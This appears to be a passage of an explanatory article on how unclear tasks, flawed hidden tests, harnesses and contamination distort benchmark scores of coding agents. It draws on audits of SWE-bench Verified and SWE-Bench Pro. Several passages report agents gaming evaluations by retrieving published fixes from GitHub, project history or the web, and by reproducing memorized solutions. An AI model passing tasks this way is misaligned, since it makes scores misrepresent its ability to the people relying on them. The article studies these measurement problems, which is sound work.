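# How unclear tasks and success measures distort benchmark comparisons of coding agents

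## How a coding benchmark turns a task into a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed collection of software tasks with an automatic way to grade the results. It tests coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit a program over many steps. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers use them to compare models, and researchers use them to track progress. Each score depends on many decisions about what to ask, where to run the code, what to check and how to add up the results.

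Suppose the request is "make this program faster", and the program takes 10 seconds to shrink a folder of photographs on one processor core. One engineer rewrites the inner loop, which cuts the time to 5 seconds on one core. A second engineer keeps the original loop but spreads the photographs over eight cores. The user now waits 2 seconds, but the cores do 12 seconds of work in total because splitting up the job adds work. Both engineers did what was requested. The second version is better for someone waiting at a laptop. The first is better on a busy server, where every core already has work, and on a machine with a single core the second version is slower than the original. The request doesn't specify which version should score higher, so whoever builds a benchmark from it has to decide.

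### From the request to the leaderboard

The designer first decides how much to spell out in the task specification, which is everything the agent learns about the job: the written request, the files, the edits it may make, and any tests or timing script it can see. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, suggests as a rule of thumb that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on whether a result passes. The photograph task, as written, does not meet that standard.

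Most tasks start from a repository (a project's source code and its history) frozen at one moment and placed in a container, a sealed software environment that anyone can recreate. The designer chooses the number of processor cores, the memory, the time limit and whether the agent may use the internet, and these choices affect scores. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, at first gave their agents internet access. In 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, and the researchers discarded those runs. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no memory or processor limits than with strict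 ones.

A language model can't open a file or run a command by itself, so a coding agent combines a model with a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and decides when it stops. A benchmark designer can run every model in the same harness or let each entrant use its own. Epoch AI, an independent research group that runs many benchmarks, considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends the leading commercial products for finding out the most that current agents can do. In both cases, the score measures the model and harness together. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ("scaffold" is another word for harness) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 of 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. The lower-scoring harness used about 65 times as much input text.

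Once the agent stops, hidden tests determine whether its code is acceptable. The benchmark designer writes these tests or takes them from the project, and chooses which behaviour they cover and where they run. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has copied the agent's files into a second container and tested them there, which prevents the agent from accessing the tests.

A task about speed also needs a workload, meaning the inputs and operations on which to time the program, and a timing rule that specifies the machine, the number of runs, and whether to measure elapsed time or processor time. It also needs something to compare the result with, such as the unmodified program (the baseline) and a human-written improvement (the reference patch). Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds, the reference patch cuts that to 4, and the agent's version takes 5. The reference patch has a speedup of 10/4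 = 2.5 and the agent's version has a speedup of 10/5 = 2, so the speedup ratio, the agent's speedup divided by the reference patch's, is 2/2.5 = 0.8. A benchmark designer could count 0.8 as a success, a failure or four-fifths of a success. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 102 optimization tasks, counts it as a failure because its threshold is 0.95.

The scoring rule combines the results on individual tasks into one score. According to Epoch AI, Terminal-Bench's score is the share of tasks solved, generally averaged over several runs of the whole set. Other rules are just as defensible and give very different scores. For example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but a 42% chance of succeeding all three times.

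The last step is the leaderboard, where the designer decides what information each entry must include. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the public records of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from GitHub, and found that only 61 of its 134 submissions had a single usable label for the model. The designer also has to decide what happens to old scores when a task changes. Terminal-Bench now encodes this in its version numbers. A change to what the agent sees or may use requires rerunning the agents, a change to the tests requires regrading the stored work, and a change to the documentation leaves the scores unchanged.

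### Tests and stopwatches

Benchmarks for coding agents use two main kinds of task. In the first, the agent repairs or extends a program, and the benchmark runs tests to check the result. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests that expose the fault must pass after the change, and the tests that passed before must still pass. In the second, the agent makes a working program faster, and the benchmark measures the new running time and tests whether the program still gives correct answers.

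Tests usually return a pass or a fail, and rerunning them on the same patch almost always gives the same result. The exceptions are flaky tests, whose results depend on timing, the network or chance.

Running time varies even when the same program runs on the same input. It might take 4.00 seconds, then 4.09, then 3.97, because other programs compete for the processor, the data may or may not already be in fast memory, and the chip adjusts its clock speed. A threshold turns the time into a pass or fail, but this noise can still change the result. If the reference patch takes 4.00 seconds and the agent's version takes 4.15, the speedup ratio is 0.964, which clears a threshold of 0.95. If the agent's version runs 2% slower the next time, the ratio is 0.945 and the same code fails.

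Scores on both kinds of benchmark also vary because the agent makes different choices each time it attempts a task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is used. Running the agent several times averages this out. On a speed task, the evaluator also has to run the finished program several times, and neither kind of repetition replaces the other.

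### Task validity and outcome validity

Repeating a benchmark run reduces noise, but some errors remain however many times it is repeated. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sorts these errors into failures of two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity holds when the benchmark's check correctly shows whether the agent did the task.

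Task validity fails when agents can complete a task through a shortcut without having the ability it tests, or when agents that have the ability can't complete it. Outcome validity fails when the check accepts bad work or rejects good work. If the task is "make this program faster", task validity fails when an agent copies the published patch from the internet, and outcome validity fails when the timing check records a speedup that exists only on the benchmark's own inputs.

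Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and added a third part on how openly developers report a benchmark's limits. They gathered 17 benchmarks that major AI companies used or that had won academic awards, and assessed ten of them in detail. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Because the researchers chose the ten for popularity and variety, the results describe benchmarks people were relying on in early 2025, but they don't show how common these flaws are in benchmarks generally.

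Zhu and colleagues' example of broken task validity is τ-bench, in which an agent plays a customer-service worker for an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the company's database unchanged. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent that does nothing also passes these tasks. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. On the airline tasks, it beat a working agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. The line between task validity and outcome validity is blurry here. In their item-by-item assessment, Zhu and colleagues list the same flaw under outcome validity, because the check was too easy to satisfy.

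KernelBench is a clearer case of failed outcome validity. Agents write routines for graphics processors, and the benchmark runs each routine on random numbers and compares the output with that of a trusted version. The tests kept the shapes of the arrays and their layout in memory fixed, so routines that would break on other shapes passed, and the share counted as correct was about 31 percentage points too high.

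Repairs have been uneven. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist on CVE-Bench, a security benchmark then in development, and removed an overestimate of 33 points. For τ-bench, Princeton University's agent leaderboard now carries a warning, on its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, and it offers a cleaned set of the other 26. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, revised the airline and shop tasks in March 2026 in *𝜏³-Bench*. Its announcement describes corrected answers, clearer tasks and tighter grading, but gives no pass rate for an agent that does nothing, so it's unclear whether such an agent can still pass any of the revised tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in the original release, an empty record of actions still satisfies 5 of the 115 shop tasks.

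Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer gives a meaningful signal. Some new benchmark papers also assess their own benchmarks against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does this and identifies the lack of a human baseline as its main gap.

### Errors that keep the order and errors that change it

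How much a flaw matters depends on what the reader uses the score for. If someone is choosing between two agents, an error that lowers both scores by the same amount doesn't affect the choice, but an error that lowers one score more than the other can lead them to choose the worse agent. The invented figures below show three agents' results on a benchmark of 100 tasks.

| Agent | Tasks it can really solve | Score when ten tasks have broken tests | Score under a tight memory limit |
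|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 36 |
| B | 55 | 45 | 52 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 47 |

In the third column, ten tasks that all three agents can solve have tests that reject every correct solution. Each agent loses 10 points, and A still leads. In the last column, the tests are sound, but the container stops any program that uses a lot of memory. Agent A tends to install large software libraries before it starts, so it loses 24 points and drops from first place to last, while B and C lose 3 each. The average score is 45 in both columns, so readers can't tell from the average which kind of error is present.

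An error that shifts every agent's score equally still distorts claims about absolute performance, such as "agents can now do half of this work". Perfectly uniform errors are also rare, because a broken task lowers the scores only of agents that would have solved it, and a task that anyone can pass raises the scores only of agents that would have failed it. This is how an agent that did nothing scored higher than GPT-4o on τ-bench.

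The memory column has a real counterpart in a Terminal-Bench task about fitting a statistical network. Anthropic's engineers saw some models begin by installing the standard Python data-science packages. Under tight limits, the container ran out of memory before the agent had started writing its solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and avoided the problem. This is one task, and the engineers measured the overall effect rigorously only on Claude models, where its direction was consistent but its size varied. Similarly, the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 improved the results of most agents that its maintainers re-tested, but by different amounts. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness gained the most, at 12.1%.

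Harnesses can cause both kinds of error. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where switching from a coding harness to a general-purpose one lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (68% to 34%) and GPT-5 (46% to 12%) by 34 points each. Because the error was the same for both models, the 22-point gap between them did not change. The same switch lowered o4-mini's score by nearly 48 points, enough to put it behind a model that had trailed it by ten points and lost only 34.

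Gaps that wide are probably due in large part to one harness being a poor fit for the work. Liu and Han compared three mature harnesses on seven models, repeating runs to measure how much scores vary when nothing is changed, and found that no harness was consistently better. Switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. Some pairings of model and harness did show a clear effect, though. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, two models swapped places depending on the harness, with two runs of each pairing. In mini-SWE-agent, HY4-Preview solved 26 and 24 tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 21 and 20. In OpenCode, HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 both times. With only 45 tasks, neither lead would be reliable on its own.

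Liu, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger set of public SWE-bench results, where which of two harnesses did better depended on the model inside it. Teams chose what to submit, so differences in their skill and effort may explain part of the pattern. If the pattern holds, subtracting a fixed number of points for each harness can't correct such a leaderboard. The correction would have to differ from model to model, and finding it would require running at least two agents both with and without the error.

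## When the hidden tests do not match the written task

SWE-bench, built in 2023, takes its tasks and hidden tests from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, rather than using tests written for the benchmark.

Work on such a project often starts with an issue, a note in which someone reports a fault or asks for a feature. A developer submits a change as a pull request, which usually contains new code and tests. The project's maintainers review the pull request and merge it into the main program once they approve it. In the benchmark, the agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the change. The merged code is the reference patch, and the developer's tests are the hidden tests.

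Taking tasks and tests from real projects saves a lot of work, and the faults are real. But the developer wrote the tests to check one change and had no reason to make them work for anyone else's solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* adds that maintainers and contributors often settle details in long exchanges, so the issue, the merged code and the tests don't always match.

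OpenAI sorts these mismatches into four types. To see how they differ, suppose someone reports that the photograph program crashes when the folder is empty. The developer who fixes it writes a new function, `find_photos`, and makes the program print "No photos found".

| Flaw | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests call `find_photos` by name, but the issue never mentions that name | Rejects correct work |
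| Underspecified prompt | The developer also made the program skip hidden files, and the tests check for this | Rejects correct work |
| Misleading prompt | The issue asks for the message "No photos", but the tests look for "No photos found" | Rejects correct work |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests only run the program on a folder with one photograph in it | Accepts incomplete work |

A missing detail makes a prompt underspecified only if a competent engineer couldn't work it out from the surrounding code. This is a judgment call, and reviewers of the same task sometimes disagree about whether it is broken.

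### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried to remove such tasks. In 2024, it had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, the best score on this set had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

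OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed, which covered 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). Of these, 49 (35.5% of the sample) had overly strict tests, 26 (18.8%) had tests for functions that the description left out, and 7 (5.1%) had other problems.

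The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI chose them because a model kept failing them, and broken tests cause failures, so the sample should contain a much larger share of broken tasks than the full benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, about 16% of the full 500. The true number is probably higher, because the engineers didn't examine the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests are unlikely to reject every correct solution, but they could still be far too lenient. Models also pass consistently when a test accepts almost anything, so an audit of failures will miss most low-coverage tests.

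The task pylint-4551 has an overly strict test. Pylint checks Python code, and one of its tools, pyreverse, draws diagrams of the classes in a program. In the issue, a user points out that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and asks for the diagrams to include them. There are many ways to do this. The developer who did it put part of the work into a new function, `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If an agent picks another name or doesn't write a separate function, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. The agent then fails the task even if its diagrams are correct.

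In sympy-18199, the issue description covers only a third of what the tests check. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds the whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue description, the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, when n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, the function should return 0 because both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17, but it doesn't. An agent can fix this by adding a check for that case.

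The original pull request also fixed two other issues and extended the function to composite values of p, which need a different method from primes. With p = 15, for instance, the equation x² = 4 modulo 15 has the roots 2, 7, 8 and 13. The hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Some evidence suggests that the hidden tests rarely reject correct work. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had maintainers of three SWE-bench projects look at 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue.

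METR's result conflicts with OpenAI's audit less than it seems to. With only 27 issues, the true rate could still be nearly 20%, and METR didn't choose the patches at random. The three projects don't include Pylint or SymPy. A flawed test can also reject a patch that is wrong anyway. OpenAI's reviewers would then count a broken task, while METR's maintainers would count a fair rejection.

### Models that remember the original fix

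The 82 flawed tasks can change the ranking of agents because some agents may pass tasks that others fail. If no agent could pass them, they would lower every score and leave the ranking mostly intact. An agent can pass pylint-4551, for example, if it happens to use the name `get_annotation`, which the written task omits. Its model may have learned the name in training, because the fix has been public for years and developers train language models on large amounts of public code. When the training data includes a benchmark's tasks or solutions, researchers call the benchmark contaminated.

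OpenAI noticed the effect in its own model, GPT-5.2. The task django-14725 comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in version 4.1. A model without that memory could have written an equally good solution and failed the tests.

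GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, that adds 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the leading score had risen in the previous six months. The model may have solved some of the 31 by guessing well from the surrounding code, so memory may not account for all of those points.

To find out whether other companies' models had the same advantage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task on the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the description, the reference patch and the tests, and it had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce details from them. For the strongest cases, a separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change and quoted the comment above it word for word.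 Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

OpenAI also reports evidence that models are more likely to succeed on problems they saw in training, because they have information that the task description leaves out. It doesn't say how much each model gained, so nobody can use these results to correct the leaderboard.

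A made-up example shows how memorized fixes could reverse a ranking. Suppose agent P solves 340 of the 418 tasks in which OpenAI found no flaws, and agent Q solves 325. P has memorized none of the original fixes and fails all 82 flawed tasks, while Q has memorized enough to pass 31 of them. Q then leads on the full benchmark, with 356 of 500 tasks (71%) to P's 340 (68%), although P does better on the tasks without known flaws (81% to 78%).

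Publishing a separate score for the sound tasks would reveal the reversal. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should provide this second score whenever a cleaner subset exists, along with audit results, checks for leaked solutions and a list of the tests' hidden requirements. The second score wouldn't remove all of the advantage from memorization, since a model may also have memorized the fix for a well-specified task, but a model that hasn't would at least have a fair chance of solving it.

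OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it publishes its own results, now carries the label "Flawed".

### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement. OpenAI's contamination test had found fewer and milder cases in it, and no model had reproduced a complete patch word for word. It also left models much more room to improve: Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, reported initial scores of 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, when most leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

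Scale AI also built its tasks from project histories, but it tried to solve unstated names by adding a list of requirements to each description. For pylint-4551, the list would require a function named `get_annotation`. This makes a strict test fair, but it leaves the agent less of the design to work out.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 random tasks done with help from Claude. It found that the tests' most common fault was leniency, and that they often checked far less than the task required. For example, one task from the forum software NodeBB requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.

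The post also describes a task from the software project flipt in which the tests require a wrong answer. The original developer had made the "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and had written tests to match. In one test, the operator should return true because the value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but the test passes only if it returns false. The project later corrected this, but the benchmark contains the earlier version, so an agent fails if it implements the operator correctly.

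OpenAI published its own audit on July 8, 2026. An automatic filter checked the task descriptions, tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents with access to the repository investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review confirmed 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers judged each task before seeing the automatic analysis, and counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

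These percentages are shares of the whole public benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. They exclude any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag. The filter was probably most likely to miss low-coverage tests, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts. This may be why OpenAI found relatively few of them (4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers), while the LessWrong audit, which used a random sample, found that leniency was the most common fault.

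In one of OpenAI's examples, which The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces to the OpenLibrary project, the agent must convert entries in a table of contents into plain text. The description specifies the exact spacing and gives examples with one space at the start of the line, but the hidden tests require two. An agent that follows the description exactly therefore fails, though it might have passed by ignoring it.

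OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. This time it didn't name a replacement, but called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Scale AI appears not to have replied publicly. A commenter on the LessWrong post checked the full set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported the problem in the benchmark's repository, but got no answer.

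Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, had reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether the patches solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve's own summary gives 25% and 8% for SWE-Bench Pro.

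Datacurve has a commercial interest in this result, and its judge can make mistakes. The attempts come from only 30 tasks on each side, so a few badly broken tasks could account for much of the 24%. Still, Datacurve, OpenAI and the LessWrong commenter used different methods, and all found that the tests wrongly reject work on a substantial part of the benchmark.

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

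Models can pass some of the broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the leading model passed 587 tasks and failed 144. OpenAI's agents confirmed that 200 tasks were broken, so the model must have passed at least 56 of those, and more if it failed any of the sound ones.

Low-coverage tests explain part of this, because they make a task easier to pass. The agents put about 30 of the broken tasks in that category. That leaves 170, which is 26 more than the number of tasks the model failed. With the engineers' figures (249 broken tasks, about 69 of them mainly low-coverage), the difference is 36. So even if the model solved every sound task, it also passed a few dozen whose flaws should have made correct solutions fail.

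An agent can still pass a task that OpenAI's audit called "broken". An overly strict test rejects many correct solutions but accepts those that happen to match the original fix, and an agent can sometimes match it by following the project's naming habits. A model may also remember the original fix, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. And if the designer left the fix where the agent can access it, the agent can look it up.

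Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, investigated this last possibility in June 2026. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 passed at its highest setting, the agent had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web, according to a summary by the software company Hyrax (2026). After Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

On most tasks where the model retrieved a fix, it could evidently have passed without retrieving it. Retrieved fixes made up 63% of its 87.1% score, or about 55 points, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14 points, to 73.0%. That 73.0% may still include fixes the model remembered from training.

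The flaws therefore both raise and lower scores. An overall score of 80.3% could be close to the model's true ability if the errors cancel out, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel out equally for every model.

Replacing one benchmark in a public ranking reversed the order of two coding agents. In June 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its combined index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from project histories. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The Codex agent had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. DeepSWE has different and larger tasks, so some of the change may reflect what the two agents are good at.

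### Tests that accept too little

Audits that start from failures reveal little about work that passes when it shouldn't. To find such work, someone has to read the code that passed. METR did this in two studies, asking in each whether the project could merge the agent's patch.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each task had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks. Four of these attempts had passed all the tests, but the reviewers judged that none was ready to merge.

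All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had documentation or formatting problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish them, about a third of the time the original work took. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji made of several characters. Its code passed all 26 test cases and did exactly what the human version did. But it was longer, did not use a function the project already had for part of the job, and lacked proper tests and documentation.

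Another task exposed a gap in the tests. The agent had to write a function that runs an operation on every item in a list. Its version returned the list at the end and skipped empty positions, while the human version returned nothing and did not skip them. The description didn't specify these behaviours and the tests didn't check them, so both versions passed. This makes the task fair to agents with different solutions, but a user whose program depends on one of these behaviours would notice the difference.

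Four passing patches from one model are a very small sample, and METR's staff reviewed them instead of the projects' own maintainers. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing. The follow-up study, published in March 2026, addressed several of these weaknesses. METR paid four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five models, covering 95 tasks. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

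The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of their decisions therefore depend on taste or on who is reviewing. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores with this correction, and 35 points lower without it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

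The choice of judge may also affect how the models rank. METR converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

| Model | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
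| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first in both columns, but the order of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reverses between them. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which the tests don't measure. The exact horizons are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. METR considers only the large overall difference between the columns well established. The reversal is therefore a reason to check rankings against human review, but it isn't yet reliable enough to rank the models by.

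Whether these rejections show a problem with the tests depends on why the patches were rejected. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, and better tests could have caught those. Others worked but were hard to read or ignored the project's conventions. Passing these working patches is correct if a SWE-bench score is read as the share of faults an agent can repair, but misleading if a manager reads it as the share of work a team could accept without changes.

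METR does not call the gap a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

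Some newer benchmarks build the maintainers' standards into the score. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has open-source maintainers write the grading criteria for each task in its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and any other patch scores a weighted total of the criteria it meets. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

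Scores were much closer together on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, where Claude Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points, compared with 19 on version 2.0. Among the six models Cognition compares, SWE-2 fell from third place to last, and its score dropped from 50.0% to 23.9%. Cognition made the tasks larger and the grading stricter at the same time, so the results don't show which change caused the drop. Cognition also wants the benchmark to reflect how well agents respect unwritten constraints. An auditor might count a missing constraint as a flaw in the prompt, but some designers leave details out on purpose.

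## When missing details are part of the test

People who ask a coding agent for help rarely write down everything they want. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compared the opening requests of 718 real sessions with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, users stated only a fault or the feature they wanted, sometimes with an extra such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that bare. The rest of the descriptions added details such as the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the fault, or the software versions involved.

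Such detailed descriptions can hide differences between agents. Suppose two agents follow a full list of requirements equally well, but only one would have thought of those requirements without the list. Both get the same score on a fully specified benchmark, but the agent that didn't need the list would be much more useful to someone who writes short requests.

A programmer ran into this problem after asking GPT-5 mini for a minimal clone of git, the program most developers use to track versions of their files. The clone passed some simple tests, but it could overwrite files outside the project's folder. Git stores each file with its path and writes it back to that path when the user switches versions. A path such as `../notes.txt` leads to the folder above, so a clone that doesn't check paths can overwrite unrelated files.

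The instructions didn't mention this danger, so a hidden test for it would count as overly strict. But adding a rule for every such edge case would make the task a test of following instructions. The programmer concluded that benchmarks should leave out requirements a human developer would find obvious and measure which ones agents miss. In a few runs against updated tests, GPT-5.2-Codex did better on average than GPT-5 mini, but it still allowed writes outside the folder 75% of the time.

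Whether the agent should have added the check depends on what the program is for. A student who wants to see how git stores files will only open their own projects, and extra safety checks make the code harder to follow. A company that opens projects from strangers needs the check, because an attacker could put a harmful path in one. "A minimal clone of git" fits both uses, so the 75% doesn't show whether the model overlooked the danger or assumed it was writing a toy. The designer could resolve this by stating the program's purpose without stating the rule, since an agent that knows the program will open strangers' projects can work out that it must check paths.

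### Details that an agent can find out

A benchmark can fairly withhold a detail if the repository reveals it, if competent developers share a convention that settles it, or if the agent may ask someone who knows. If none of these reveals the detail, the agent can only guess, and the hidden tests shouldn't enforce it.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Its system writes extra tests for patches that have already passed a benchmark. The tests check requirements stated in the task description and those that follow from the description and the project's documented behaviour. Each new test must pass on the reference patch and fail on the agent's patch, and a second AI agent rejects tests that check for something the description doesn't require. On five benchmarks, 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%) failed at least one such test. That figure depends on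 AI agents' judgment of what a description implies, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is "not always sharp".

In one of their cases, testing a detail missing from the description would clearly be fair. An agent had to let users of ABS, a scripting language, assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. The command `a[::-1] = a` should then reverse the list `a`. But the agent's code overwrote the list while still reading from it, so it would turn 1, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1. Although the description never mentions assigning a list to itself, programmers expect an assignment to use the old values. The benchmark had no hidden test for this.

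By contrast, an agent can't infer the function name `get_annotation` in pylint-4551, because neither the repository nor any convention leads to it. Letting the agent ask questions wouldn't necessarily help, because the person who reported the fault had no reason to know what a developer would later call the function. A simulated user who knew the name would make the task solvable, but would also know more than a real user would.

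Reasonable engineers could disagree about a third case, which involves scc, a program that counts lines of code. According to the task description, a setting such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv` must send the output to the file whose name follows the colon. The description doesn't cover file names that contain a colon themselves. The reference patch handles such names, many agents' patches don't, and the benchmark's tests don't include them.

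A careful engineer might anticipate the problem, since Linux allows colons in file names and a full Windows path usually contains one, as in `C:\out.csv`. But the description uses the colon as a separator, and many programs forbid their separators inside names. Yao and colleagues blame the description and suggest adding that everything after the first colon is the file name. A test would be easier to defend if scc already accepted such names elsewhere, because the agent could then copy that behaviour.

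### Agents that can ask questions

A one-line clarifying question would settle the colon case. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents ask such questions, includes a task in which the user asks the agent to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting it, and in which order. CodeLlama-70B, an older model, sorted the items by ID without asking.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o replace each issue with a short summary that conveyed the general problem but left out the details needed to solve it. The hidden tests stayed the same. Each agent then worked under three conditions:

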